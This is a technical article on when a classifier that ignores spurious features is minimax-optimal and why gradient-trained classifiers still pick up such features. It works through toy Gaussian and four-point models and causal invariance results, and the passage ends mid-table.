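# When ignoring spurious features is the robust choice, and why gradient-trained classifiers do not make it

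## The problem, its terms and two small models

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, and a training algorithm chooses that function by fitting it to labelled examples. Some features of an input predict its label everywhere, as an animal's shape predicts its species. Others, called spurious features, predict the label only because of how the examples were collected. A classifier that relies on spurious features can do very well on data like its training data and badly on other data. Whether ignoring spurious features is the safest choice is a separate question from whether ordinary training produces a classifier that ignores them.

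The usual example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a rule that uses the animal's shape and a rule that uses the background agree on nearly every picture. At test time the backgrounds swap. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes the most extreme case, in which every cow is in a desert and every camel is in a meadow. The shape rule then works as well as before, while the background rule gets every picture wrong.

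The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which printed a commercial image tagger's output on three photographs. The top label for a cow in an alpine pasture was "cow", at 0.99. The other two photographs showed cows by the sea. For one, the top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no animal, and for the other, the closest label to "cow" was "mammal". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) added camels and presented the example as a thought experiment. Beery and colleagues measured error rates on different pictures, taken by automatic wildlife cameras at 20 sites in the American Southwest. Their network misclassified 19.06% of new pictures from the sites it had trained on and 41.04% of pictures from other sites.

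The figures and the network both date from 2018, though *WildIng* (2026), on recognising wildlife across regions, still uses the dataset as one of its two tests. The figures also don't measure the effect of the background alone, because lighting and camera angle change with the site too. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, both error rates fell by more than half, to 8.14% at old sites and 19.56% at new ones, but the relative gap between them grew.

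### Environments, features and risk

An *environment* is one of the data distributions on which a classifier is trained or may be tested; some papers say "domain". Write P_e for the distribution in environment e, x for the input and y for the label, which is +1 (cow) or -1 (camel). The classifier computes a number f(x) and predicts its sign. Its *risk* in environment e is its expected loss there, and its *worst-case risk* is the largest of these over all environments under consideration:

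R_e(f) = E_e[loss(f(x), y)]

R_worst(f) = max over e of R_e(f)

A *minimax-optimal classifier* is an f with the smallest possible R_worst(f). Which classifiers are minimax-optimal depends on which environments the maximum is taken over. For the animals, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) includes cows and camels on beaches or grass in any proportion. The training environments usually span a much narrower range. For instance, the formal version of the example in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) has three training environments, in which background and animal agree 95%, 97% and 99% of the time.

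A function h(x) of the input is an *invariant feature* if its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. With two classes this means that

P_e(y = +1 | h(x) = t)

has the same value for every e, whatever t is. If the value changes between environments, h is a *spurious feature*. Invariance is therefore relative to a list of environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, who use this definition, point out that animal appearance stops being invariant once the list includes pictures taken in total darkness.

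Papers define invariant and spurious features differently. Nagarajan and colleagues define the invariant features as whatever the minimax-optimal classifier uses, and call the rest spurious. That suits their study of training, but it makes "the robust classifier ignores spurious features" true by definition. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) starts from an ideal distribution in which every combination of label and background has equal weight, and defines the robust representation as the most compressed summary of the input that keeps all the input's information about the label. If invariant features are defined by their stable relation to the label, whether the most robust classifier ignores everything else depends on the environments.

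The word "spurious" also has causal connotations that the definition does not need. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) calls these features "environmental" instead, because a label can cause a feature whose strength varies from place to place, and the correlation between them is then genuine.

The *invariant classifier* is the best classifier among those that use only invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues stress that it generally differs from the best classifier for any one environment, which uses every informative feature available. The two coincide if the invariant feature is *fully predictive*, meaning that it determines the label without error. An informative feature that predicts the label with some error is *partially predictive*.

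### Loss, margin and groups

The *margin* of a classifier on an example is y·f(x). It is positive when the prediction is correct, and its size grows with the classifier's confidence. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and the risk is then just the error rate. Gradient descent cannot work with that loss, because it is flat almost everywhere, so training normally uses the *logistic loss*

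log(1 + exp(-y·f(x))).

The logistic loss is about 0.69 at margin 0, 0.13 at margin 2 and 2.13 at margin -2. It never reaches zero, so increasing the margin of a correct prediction always lowers its loss.

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) pools the n training examples from all environments and picks the f with the smallest average loss:

(1/n) · Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i), summed over i = 1, ..., n.

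Pooling data from different environments hides how they differ. In the example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture in one environment and 90% in another. An equal mix of the two shows only the average, 85%, and loses the variation between environments, which was the only clue that the background is unreliable.

Suppose the spurious feature x_sp takes only two values, positive for grass and negative for sand. The *majority group* consists of the training examples on which it agrees with the label, y·x_sp > 0, and the *minority group* of those on which it disagrees, y·x_sp < 0. The accuracy on a group g is Acc_g(f) = P(y·f(x) > 0 | g), and

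worst-group accuracy = min(Acc_maj(f), Acc_min(f)).

Many papers split each group again by label and take the minimum over four.

Worst-group accuracy is a worst-case risk in disguise. Let environments differ only in the share p of examples on which background and label agree, and write err for 1 - Acc. The error in such an environment is

p·err_maj(f) + (1 - p)·err_min(f),

a straight line in p. Its maximum over p from 0 to 1 therefore sits at one end, and equals the larger of the two group errors. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, make this argument for any number of groups. They also supplied the field's standard benchmark, Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. A network that they trained there by ERM fitted every training image and reached 97.3% average test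 accuracy, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

The argument assumes that only the group proportions change while the pictures inside each group stay the same, so high worst-group accuracy is a guarantee only against changes in those proportions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the minority group itself, still using worst-group and average accuracy as its two measures. The performance of PDE, a competing method that had been slightly ahead on the original data, then dropped by about 34.7%.

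### The four-point model

The smallest version of the cow and camel problem comes from Nagarajan and colleagues. The input has two coordinates. The invariant feature equals the label, x_inv = y, so it is fully predictive. The spurious feature is +B or -B for some fixed B > 0, and its sign agrees with the label with probability p, where p is at least 0.5 and below 1 in training. If both labels are equally common, the training distribution is:

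| Picture | y | x_inv | x_sp | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | +B | p/2 | majority |
| Camel on sand | -1 | -1 | -B | p/2 | majority |
| Cow on sand | +1 | +1 | -B | (1 - p)/2 | minority |
| Camel on grass | -1 | -1 | +B | (1 - p)/2 | minority |

A linear classifier f(x) = w_inv·x_inv + w_sp·x_sp has margin w_inv + B·w_sp on the majority group and w_inv - B·w_sp on the minority group. Using x_inv alone gives zero error in every environment, while using x_sp alone gives error 1 - p, which is 5% at p = 0.95 and 100% at p = 0, when the backgrounds swap completely. Test environments may change p, and in a harsher variant x_sp may also take values other than the two seen in training, ±B.

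### The two-Gaussian model

In this model, the invariant feature only partially predicts the label. Given the label y, the invariant feature x_inv is normal with mean y and variance 1, and the spurious feature x_sp is normal with mean a·y and variance 1. The two features are independent given y, both labels are equally common, and the number a changes between environments. This simplifies the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues to one invariant and one spurious feature. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses a larger, related model, in which a single training set mixes examples with a = 1 (the majority) and a = -1 (the minority).

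Bayes' rule shows why x_inv is called invariant and x_sp spurious. The probability of y = +1 given x_inv is 1/(1 + exp(-2·x_inv)) in every environment. Given x_sp, the probability is 1/(1 + exp(-2a·x_sp)), which changes with a and reverses direction when a changes sign.

Consider the classifier sign(u·x_inv + v·x_sp). Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged, so one may set u² + v² = 1. To find its error in environment a, write x_inv = y + ε₁ and x_sp = a·y + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard normal noise. Since y² = 1, the margin is

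y·(u·x_inv + v·x_sp) = u + a·v + y·(u·ε₁ + v·ε₂).

The noise term is normal with mean 0 and variance u² + v² = 1, and multiplying it by ±1 does not alter that. So the margin is normal with mean u + av and variance 1. The classifier errs when the margin is negative, which happens with probability

error in environment a = Φ(-(u + av)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A few values give a feel for it:

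| Weights | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only (u = 1, v = 0) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Equal weights (u = v = 0.71) | 7.9% | 24.0% | 50.0% |
| Spurious feature only (u = 0, v = 1) | 15.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% |

At a = 1 the spurious feature is as informative as the invariant one, and a classifier that ignores it makes twice as many mistakes as one that uses both. A simple explanation of why training picks up spurious features is therefore that they carry information the invariant feature lacks. Nagarajan and colleagues object that this explanation is incomplete, because classifiers also use the background in tasks where the animal's shape is enough to determine the label. The four-point model tests that case.

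### Two questions

The classifier with the lowest worst-case risk depends on the loss and the set of environments, not on the training algorithm. The classifier that training returns depends on the training data, the loss and the algorithm. Papers in this area move easily from one to the other, but knowing which classifier has the lowest worst-case risk is not enough to know which one training will return.

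One reason is that ERM cannot account for environments that contributed no training data. Suppose all the training data in the two-Gaussian model come from a = 1. If a stays between 0.9 and 1.1 at test time, equal weights have a worst-case error of about 9%, compared with 15.9% for the invariant classifier. If a may be -1 at test time, the error of equal weights rises to 50%, while the invariant classifier's remains 15.9%. The training data are the same in both cases, so ERM learns the same classifier, which cannot be the right choice in both.

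The problem remains even when the invariant classifier makes no mistakes. In the four-point model, compare f(x) = x_inv with g(x) = x_inv + 0.5·x_sp/B. Both classify every training example correctly. f has margin 1 on every example, while g has margin 1.5 on the majority and 0.5 on the minority. Suppose that in a test environment the spurious feature is three times as large and always has the opposite sign to the label. The margin of g becomes 1 - 1.5 = -0.5, so it misclassifies every example, while f's margin stays at 1. Yet g has the lower logistic loss in training, averaging 0.23 at p = 0.9 compared with 0.31 for f. Part of this gap comes from g's larger weights, but with B = 1, scaling f up to the same weight norm only lowers its loss to 0.28.

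*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves the same kind of result for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss. Two input coordinates together determine the label, and a third, spurious coordinate agrees with it most of the time. This kind of network can represent a classifier that makes no errors in any group. But with high probability, training produces a network whose accuracy tends to 1 on the majority group and to 0 on the minority group as the input dimension grows. These limits are the accuracies of a classifier that uses only the spurious coordinate. The proof requires the minority group's share of the data to shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar report what they call preliminary evidence that, when this share is constant, the network eventually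 learns the true rule without forgetting the spurious one.

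## When ignoring spurious features is optimal in the worst case

The claim that the most robust classifier ignores spurious features is either a theorem or a tautology, depending on how invariance is defined. Nagarajan and colleagues define the invariant features using a minimax-optimal classifier, h*, so the claim is true by definition. Koyama and Yamaguchi define invariance as a property of the data, a constant P(y | h(x)) across environments, so the invariant classifier may not have the lowest worst-case risk. Proving that it does requires conditions on the set of environments.

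### A proof for the simplest case

Let the input consist of x_inv and x_sp, and suppose that two things hold:

- The joint distribution of x_inv and y is the same in every environment.
- In some environment, or in some mixture of environments, x_sp carries no information about y beyond what x_inv already carries.

We sample from a mixture by picking environment e with probability λ_e and then drawing an example from e. The mixture need not be an environment that anyone expects to see at test time.

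Under these two assumptions no classifier has a lower worst-case risk than the invariant classifier. To see this, write f for an arbitrary classifier, f_inv for the invariant classifier and Q for the mixture. Then

R_worst(f) ≥ Σ λ_e · R_e(f) = R_Q(f) ≥ R_Q(f_inv) = R_worst(f_inv).

The first inequality in the chain holds because the largest of several numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. The average of the risks equals the risk on the mixture because risk is an expectation. The next inequality uses the assumption about x_sp. On Q, the best prediction depends on the label probabilities given both features, which equal those given x_inv alone. So the classifier with the lowest possible risk on Q (its *Bayes risk*) uses only x_inv, and that classifier is f_inv. Finally, the risk of f_inv depends only on the joint distribution of x_inv and y, which never changes, so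 f_inv has the same risk on Q as in each environment.

The argument holds for the error rate, the logistic loss and the squared loss, and f may be any function of the input. But it assumes that f_inv is available, which in practice means that someone has identified the invariant feature and has enough data to fit a classifier to it.

If the environments in the two-Gaussian model include a = 0, no classifier has a lower worst-case error than the invariant classifier, whose error is Φ(-1), about 15.9%, in every environment. At a = 0 the spurious feature is N(0, 1) whatever the label, so it is pure noise.

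The set a ∈ {-2, +2} is less obvious, because in each of its two environments the spurious feature is the more informative one. Someone who knew the sign of a could reach an error of Φ(-2), about 2.3%, with x_sp alone, and Φ(-√5), about 1.3%, with both features. But consider the equal mixture. Given y = +1, x_sp is N(2, 1) half the time and N(-2, 1) the other half. Given y = -1, it is N(-2, 1) half the time and N(2, 1) the other half, which is the same distribution. The density of the pair given y is therefore

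(density of x_inv given y) · (a function of x_sp that does not involve y),

and the second factor cancels in Bayes' rule. The mixture leaves x_sp uninformative although neither environment does, and the lowest worst-case error is again 15.9%.

For example, a classifier with a small spurious weight (u = 0.98, v = 0.2) has an error of 8.4% at a = 2 and 28.1% at a = -2. The worst case is far above the 15.9% error from ignoring the spurious feature. The average, 18.2%, is also higher, because the gain in one environment is smaller than the loss in the other.

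The bound applies to a classifier that classifies each input on its own. A method that adapts to a large batch of unlabelled test inputs could do much better, because the mean of x_inv·x_sp equals a, so the batch would reveal the sign of a. The bound also does not cover sets with no uninformative case, such as a between 0.9 and 1.1, where equal weights beat the invariant classifier.

### When the invariant feature's own distribution changes

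Fixing the joint distribution of x_inv and y is a stronger assumption than invariance, which fixes only the probability of y given x_inv and lets the distribution of x_inv vary across environments. If that distribution varies, a single uninformative environment is no longer enough to guarantee that ignoring spurious features is optimal in the worst case.

For example, suppose that some wildlife pictures are sharp and others blurry. The apparent shape of the animal matches the label on 95% of sharp pictures and 70% of blurry ones, everywhere. Shape and sharpness together therefore form an invariant feature. In environment A, 90% of the pictures are sharp and the background is random. In environment B, 90% are blurry and the background agrees with the label 90% of the time. Compare a classifier that always goes by shape with one that goes by shape on sharp pictures and by background on blurry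 ones:

| Classifier | Error in A | Error in B | Error in B with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape always | 7.5% | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| Background when blurry | 9.5% | 9.5% | 45.5% |

If A and B are the only environments, the classifier that uses the background has the lower worst-case error, 9.5% against 27.5%, even though the background is useless in A. This happens because A has few blurry pictures, so a bad rule for blurry pictures adds little error there. Adding the environment in the last column, which has as many blurry pictures as B but random backgrounds, reverses the result.

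Koyama and Yamaguchi generalize this to the *controllability condition*. They describe an environment by two independent settings, one that affects the distribution of the feature h(x) and one that does not. A lemma supplies this split when the distribution of environments is smooth enough. The condition holds if, for every environment in the set under consideration, one can keep the first setting and change the second to get an environment, also in the set, where y is independent of the whole input x given h(x).

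The paper illustrates the condition with a photograph of a dog on grass. Wind and lighting affect how the dog looks, but a studio can reproduce both in front of a green screen, where the background gives no information about the label. If the set of environments includes such a studio shot for every outdoor shot, the animal's appearance satisfies the condition. If the set contains only pictures of animals in their natural habitats, the condition fails, and the background keeps useful information in every environment.

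By their theorem, if an invariant feature h(x) satisfies the condition, then E[y | h(x)] has the lowest worst-case risk. When labels are coded as 0 and 1, this predictor is the probability that y = 1 given h(x). The result holds for a family of convex losses that includes the squared loss and cross-entropy. The proof starts with any competing predictor f and any environment e, then moves to the partner environment e' that the condition provides.

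1. In e', replace f(x) by its average over all inputs that share the same h(x). Because the rest of the input has no bearing on the label there, and the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality shows that averaging cannot raise the risk.
2. The averaged predictor depends only on h(x), and h(x) and y have the same joint distribution in e' as in e. So its risk in e' equals its risk in e.
3. Among predictors that depend only on h(x), none has a lower risk in e than E[y | h(x)].

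So for every environment e there is some environment e' in which f does no better than E[y | h(x)] does in e. Taking the maximum over all environments gives the theorem.

The theorem proves that the conditions are sufficient, although the paper's abstract calls them "necessary". Controllability is not necessary, because in the case a ∈ {-2, +2} the invariant classifier is optimal even though x_sp is informative in both environments. Allowing mixtures covers this case. It is then enough that for every environment e, some mixture Q has the same joint distribution of h(x) and y as e and leaves the rest of the input uninformative. Then R_worst(f) ≥ R_Q(f) ≥ R_Q(f_inv) = R_e(f_inv) for every e, by the same steps as in the simplest case. This version also covers the error rate, which is not among the losses in Koyama and Yamaguchi's theorem.

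An older theorem rests on a stronger requirement. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, considered a set S of input coordinates such that the distribution of y given x_S is the same everywhere. They proved, for linear relations and squared loss, that regressing y on x_S alone minimises the worst-case error over all distributions that share this conditional distribution. As Koyama and Yamaguchi read the proof, it needs, for every environment e, another environment e' with

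P_e'(x, y) = P_e(x_S, y) · P_e(x_N),

where x_N stands for the remaining coordinates. In e' the remaining coordinates keep their old distribution but become independent of everything else. Controllability asks for less. Imagine a studio that always uses a large green backdrop for animals that look large and a small one for animals that look small. The backdrop is not independent of the animal's appearance, so this studio fails the product condition. It still adds nothing about the label for a viewer who can see the animal, and that is all controllability requires.

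### Choosing among invariant features

A problem can have many invariant features. In the two-Gaussian model, x_inv is invariant, and so is its sign. A constant is also invariant, because both labels are equally common in every environment, but a classifier based on it is wrong half the time in each one.

The *maximal invariant predictor* of Koyama and Yamaguchi uses a feature h that maximises the mutual information I(y; h(x)) among all features for which P(y | h(x)) is constant across environments. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing h(x) reduces uncertainty about the label. It is about 0.49 bits for x_inv, about 0.37 bits for the sign of x_inv and 0 for the constant. The sign gives the same error rate as x_inv but discards the input's distance from the boundary, which a classifier trained on the logistic loss uses to set its confidence.

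Their result on this predictor assumes that at least one invariant feature satisfies the controllability condition and that all the other invariant features can be computed from a single one, h_0. Under these assumptions, h_0 maximises the mutual information and E[y | h_0(x)] has the lowest worst-case risk. The result adds a quantity to maximise to the controllability theorem, so one need not know in advance which feature satisfies the condition. Checking invariance across environments that supplied no data is still as hard as before, and methods such as invariant risk minimisation have to work from the training environments.

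Maximising over all invariant features matters because an invariant feature's distribution can still change between environments. Koyama and Yamaguchi built a test from images of handwritten digits in which the blue channel is either on or off. The label disagrees with the digit's class (0 to 4, or 5 to 9) on 25% of images when blue is off, rising to 75% when it is on. The share of images with blue on changes between environments, so a method that keeps only features with a constant distribution would wrongly discard the channel. A classifier that predicts the label from the digit, and reverses its prediction when blue is on, is right 75% of the time in every environment. Using the digit alone, it would be right only 25% of the time when blue is on in every image.

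### Causal parents

The conditions so far concern which distributions the set of environments contains. With causal models, we can derive such conditions from assumptions about how the data arise. A *structural causal model* computes each variable from some of the others, its *parents*, plus independent noise. A variable is a *child* of y if y is one of its parents. An *intervention* replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules unchanged. Each environment is the original model under some intervention.

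The distribution of the label y given its parents depends only on the rule for y, so it stays the same as long as no intervention changes that rule. The parents of y are therefore an invariant feature. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) illustrates this with an insurer that predicts claims from a car's safety equipment and colour. Both correlate with claims, but only the equipment affects them. A driver who repaints the car to get a lower premium breaks the correlation between colour and claims, while a driver who installs safety equipment changes both the prediction and the true risk.

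The label's causal parents are stable, and they are also optimal in the worst case if the interventions are strong enough. Suppose that, for every environment e, the set also contains an environment e' in which independent noise replaces each child of the label. In a model without cycles, no parent of the label is downstream of its children, so this change leaves the joint distribution of the parents and the label as it was in e. The label influences other variables only through its children, so the change also removes that influence. In e', then, the other inputs add no information about y once the parents are known. The partner-environment argument therefore applies, and the best predictor based on the parents has the lowest worst-case risk. Arbitrary interventions on all the inputs include these replacements, which is why causal parents are usually said to be optimal under arbitrary interventions.

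A regression example in Koyama and Yamaguchi shows how much a predictor can gain or lose by using a spurious feature. In it, x_1 is standard normal, y = x_1 + noise and x_2 = c·y + noise, where each noise term has variance 1 and c changes between environments. Predicting y from its parent x_1 alone gives a mean squared error of 1 whatever c is. At c = 1 the best predictor is (x_1 + x_2)/2, with error 0.5, but its error rises to 3.5 at c = -1. At c = 0 the child x_2 is pure noise, so if the set of environments includes c = 0, no predictor has a worst-case error below 1.

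Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compared the two approaches on average rather than in the worst case. They used a Gaussian model like this one, with c drawn at random for each environment. They proved that if c has mean zero, regression on the pooled data has a larger expected error on new environments than regression on the invariant inputs. If the mean is not zero, the invariant predictor has the smaller expected error only when c varies enough, so pooling can be better when the spurious relation is nearly stable.

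It is easy to read too much into their worst-case theorem. It compares predictors over every distribution in which y given x_S stays the same, so changing S changes the set of environments too. In the two-Gaussian model even the empty set qualifies as S, because the labels are always balanced. Over all distributions with balanced labels, the worst-case error can't be lower than 50%, since in some of them the inputs carry no information about the label, so a coin flip is optimal. The theorem is correct, but it covers a much larger set of environments than anyone meant. Kühne and colleagues raise the same objection in general terms: the theorem protects against shifts that may be impossible, and it gives no way to choose which invariant set to use. They also extend it from regression to binary classification, where the same problem remains. The extension covers the log loss, the Brier score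 (squared error of a predicted probability) and every other loss for which the true conditional probability is the unique best prediction.

Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that one can test whether the distribution of y given the chosen features x_S is the same across the training environments, but not whether it will be the same in the test environment. They doubt that any nontrivial guarantee is possible without some assumption that the invariance extends to the test environment.

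### The stable blanket

Restricting a classifier to the label's causal parents can discard useful features. In a causal reading of the two-Gaussian model where the label generates both features, the label has no parents, so a classifier that uses only parents has to guess and has 50% error. Yet x_inv, a child of the label, is perfectly reliable because no intervention acts on it.

The *stable blanket* keeps such children. To construct it, Kühne and colleagues first mark as forbidden every child of the label that an intervention can change directly, along with everything downstream of those children. The stable blanket then consists of

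- the parents of the label,
- the children of the label that are not forbidden, and
- the other parents of those children.

A child of the label is easier to interpret when its other parents are known. For example, if a fever can come from either the disease one wants to predict or a recent vaccination, knowing about the vaccination makes the fever more informative. In the two-Gaussian model, the stable blanket contains only x_inv, which gives an error of 15.9%. When interventions can affect every child of the label, the stable blanket contains only the label's parents.

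The idea of the stable blanket is older, but earlier work had shown only that it is best on average among invariant sets. Kühne and colleagues prove that, among all predictors that avoid the forbidden variables, the one based on the stable blanket has the lowest risk in each environment separately. So it is never worse than the parent-based predictor anywhere. Whether a predictor that does use forbidden variables could have a lower worst-case risk is a harder question, and they give two alternative conditions under which none can:

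- For every environment e there is an environment e' in which the stable blanket has the same distribution as in e and the forbidden variables add no information about y to the permitted ones.
- Every child of y downstream of a manipulable child is itself manipulable, and for every environment there is another that replaces all manipulable children by independent noise and leaves the other rules unchanged.

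The condition on forbidden variables has the same form as controllability, with the stable blanket as the feature. The condition on children of y is easier to check, because the causal graph shows whether part of it holds. Both conditions require at least some of the interventions in the set of environments to be strong. If interventions can shift a variable only by a bounded amount, the variable may remain informative in every environment, and either condition may fail.

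It is also enough to have a sequence of environments, each with the same distribution of the stable blanket as e, along which the advantage of each environment's best predictor over the stable-blanket predictor shrinks to zero. In the two-Gaussian model, suppose a takes every value above 0 and up to 1. The spurious feature then helps in every environment, its association with the label always has the same sign, and no mixture of environments makes it uninformative. But a can be arbitrarily close to 0, so no classifier can guarantee an error below 15.9%. The invariant classifier is optimal in the worst case even though in each environment some other classifier beats it.

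The restriction on the graph is needed too. In a counterexample by Kühne and colleagues, one child of the label, x_1, copies the label perfectly when another, manipulable child x_2 is 0, and with error probability p < 1/2 when x_2 = 1. Both children are forbidden, so the stable blanket is empty and its Brier score is 0.25. A predictor that uses x_1 and x_2 together has a score of at most p(1 - p) in every environment, or 0.09 at p = 0.1, because manipulating x_2 can make x_1 less reliable but never useless. For regression, Kühne and colleagues prove that every graph that violates the restriction allows some model in which the stable blanket is not optimal.

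A complete graph is rarely available in real cases. US credit scores have long counted accounts on which an applicant is only an authorised user, and companies sell applicants a place on a stranger's well-kept account. Brevoort, Avery and Canner, cited by Kühne and colleagues, estimate that one such account moves 28% of "subprime" borrowers into a higher category without changing how they repay. The manipulable variable is obvious here. Leaving authorised-user accounts out of the score has no statistically detectable effect on overall accuracy but significantly lowers accuracy for applicants with at most two accounts of their own.

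In a physical experiment, the same researchers found that the graph was unreliable. They used a light tunnel with adjustable coloured light and sensors at three positions, derived a binary label from the infrared sensor at position 1, and allowed the sensors at position 3 to be manipulated. In the available graph, the stable blanket contained only the light setting. Statistical tests contradicted that graph, and the researchers suspected a hidden common influence on the sensors, such as background lighting. With that influence added to the graph, the stable blanket also includes the sensors at position 2. The larger set gave a lower squared error, and the errors of both sets stayed nearly constant under manipulation. The predictor that used every sensor did worst under large manipulations. The mistaken graph therefore reduced accuracy without reducing robustness, though a graph that missed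 a manipulable variable could have reduced both.

Hidden causes can also leave no single best invariant set. In another example by Kühne and colleagues, the input x_1 alone is invariant, and so is the pair (x_2, x_3), but all three together are not. Which set is better depends on b, the strength of the label's effect on x_1. At b = 2 the squared errors are 0.20 for x_1 and 0.75 for the pair, while at b = 0.5 they are 0.80 and 0.75. The graph is the same at both values, so no rule based only on the graph can choose the better set in both cases. The example also breaks the second assumption behind the maximal invariant predictor, because any feature that determines both x_1 and the pair determines the whole input, which is not invariant. However, a function that combines x_1 with x_3 - x_2 is invariant and has a lower squared error than either set, about 0.19 at b = 2 and 0.63 at b = 0.5.

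### Ties when the invariant feature is fully predictive

If x_inv determines the label, x_sp adds no further information about it, so the invariant classifier has zero worst-case error and is optimal for any set of environments. But classifiers that use x_sp may also reach zero worst-case error, and then the invariant classifier's optimality is no argument against using the spurious feature.

In the four-point model, the margins of a linear classifier on the majority and minority groups are both positive whenever

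w_inv > B·|w_sp|.

Every classifier that satisfies this inequality classifies all four points correctly, so it has zero error for every p from 0 to 1, including p = 0, when the backgrounds swap completely. A quarter of all weight vector directions satisfy the inequality when B = 1, but about 3% do when B = 10, because the same spurious weight then has ten times the effect.

The mixture proof shows why the tie occurs. A competitor f matches the invariant classifier's error on Q if it makes the best prediction on every input that Q produces. In the two-Gaussian model with a = 0 in the set, every pair of real numbers can occur, so f has to agree with the sign of x_inv almost everywhere. In the four-point model, it only has to agree on four inputs.

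Several changes to the problem narrow the tie or remove it. If the spurious feature may be up to k times as large at test time as in training, the condition becomes w_inv > k·B·|w_sp|, and if k has no limit, only w_sp = 0 is safe. Some animals may also be hard to recognise, so that y·x_inv can be as small as m. Zero worst-case error on ±B then requires m·w_inv > B·|w_sp|, or w_sp = 0 if y·x_inv can be arbitrarily close to zero.

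The choice of loss also matters. When p may take any value from 0 to 1, the worst-case logistic loss depends only on the smaller of the two group margins, w_inv - B·|w_sp|. Among weight vectors of equal norm, the one with w_sp = 0 has the largest such margin, so the invariant classifier is the unique optimum when the norm is limited. Without a limit there is no optimum, because scaling up any classifier with w_inv > B·|w_sp| drives its loss towards zero in every environment.

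These ties also affect the definition that Nagarajan and colleagues start from. If x_sp can only be ±B, x_inv + 0.5·x_sp/B has zero worst-case error, just as x_inv does, and choosing it as h* would make the background an invariant feature. The definition identifies the animal's shape as the invariant feature only if the set of environments or the loss rules out such classifiers.

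## When the best worst-case classifier uses the spurious feature

The proofs above rely on an environment, or a mixture of environments, in which the spurious feature carries no extra information about the label. If no such environment or mixture exists, ignoring the spurious feature can reduce accuracy without improving worst-case accuracy. The two-Gaussian model is simple enough that we can work out exactly when this happens.

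### Solving the model for an interval of shifts

Let a, the strength of the spurious feature, take any value from a_min to a_max. With weights scaled so that u² + v² = 1, a linear classifier has error Φ(-(u + av)). Its worst-case error occurs where u + av is smallest, which is at a_min if v is positive and at a_max if v is negative.

The best worst-case weights are those that would be best at the value of a closest to zero in the interval. Suppose a_min is above 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, u + a_min·v is at most √(1 + a_min²), and it reaches that value when (u, v) is proportional to (1, a_min). A negative v does worse, since u + av is then below 1. If the interval contains 0, then u + av equals u at a = 0, which is at most 1, so u = 1 and v = 0 is best. For negative intervals, the same argument applies with the signs of a and v reversed.

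| Interval for a | Best weights (invariant : spurious) | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| -1 to 2 | 1 : 0 | 15.9% |
| 0.1 to 2 | 1 : 0.1 | 15.7% |
| 0.5 to 2 | 1 : 0.5 | 13.2% |
| 1 to 2 | 1 : 1 | 7.9% |
| 2 to 3 | 1 : 2 | 1.3% |

No nonlinear classifier improves on these numbers. For a positive interval, the weights (1, a_min) give the best possible classifier at a = a_min, and its error falls as a grows. The logistic loss gives the same direction, with raw output 2·x_inv + 2·a_min·x_sp, because a larger a raises the margin on every example.

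On the interval from 1 to 2, the equal-weight classifier has an error of 7.9% at 1 and 1.7% at 2. The invariant classifier has an error of 15.9% throughout, so it is worse in every environment in the set. The upper end of the interval does not affect whether a robust classifier uses x_sp. It would still use x_sp even if the strength of the feature's relation to the label varied a hundredfold, as long as the relation was never weaker than some known positive amount.

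### Nobody observes the set of environments

Suppose the training environments have a = 1, 1.5 and 2. From these data, we cannot tell whether a always stays between 1 and 2, can drop to 0.5, or can reverse sign, and more data from the same environments would not help. The best worst-case classifier gives the spurious feature a relative weight of 1 in the first case, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the third.

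Knowing where a classifier will run can settle whether it should use the background. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's case of animals photographed only in their natural habitats, the controllability condition fails and the background stays informative. A classifier for wildlife cameras might reasonably use sand as evidence for a camel, but a classifier for zoo pictures should not, even if both are trained on the same pictures.

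A wrong guess costs more in one direction than in the other:

| Relative spurious weight | a = 1 | a = 0 | a = -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 18.6% | 32.7% |
| 1 | 7.9% | 24.0% | 50.0% |

Guarding against a reversal that does not happen loses 8 percentage points at a = 1, while wrongly ruling one out loses 34 points at a = -1. The half weight is not the best worst-case choice for any interval containing 0, but it is a tempting compromise because it keeps most of the gain at a = 1 and takes about half of the loss at a = -1.

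### Shifts of limited size

A regression example shows the effect of limiting the size of a shift. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model of skin cancer with two causes, x_1 and x_2, and two symptoms, x_3 and x_4. The label is a number, y = x_1 + x_2 + noise, and each symptom equals y plus its own noise. All noise terms have variance 1. From the training population to the test population, the equations for x_1, x_2 and x_3 each gain a constant t, while the equation for x_4 stays the same.

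| Features used | Squared error in the test population |
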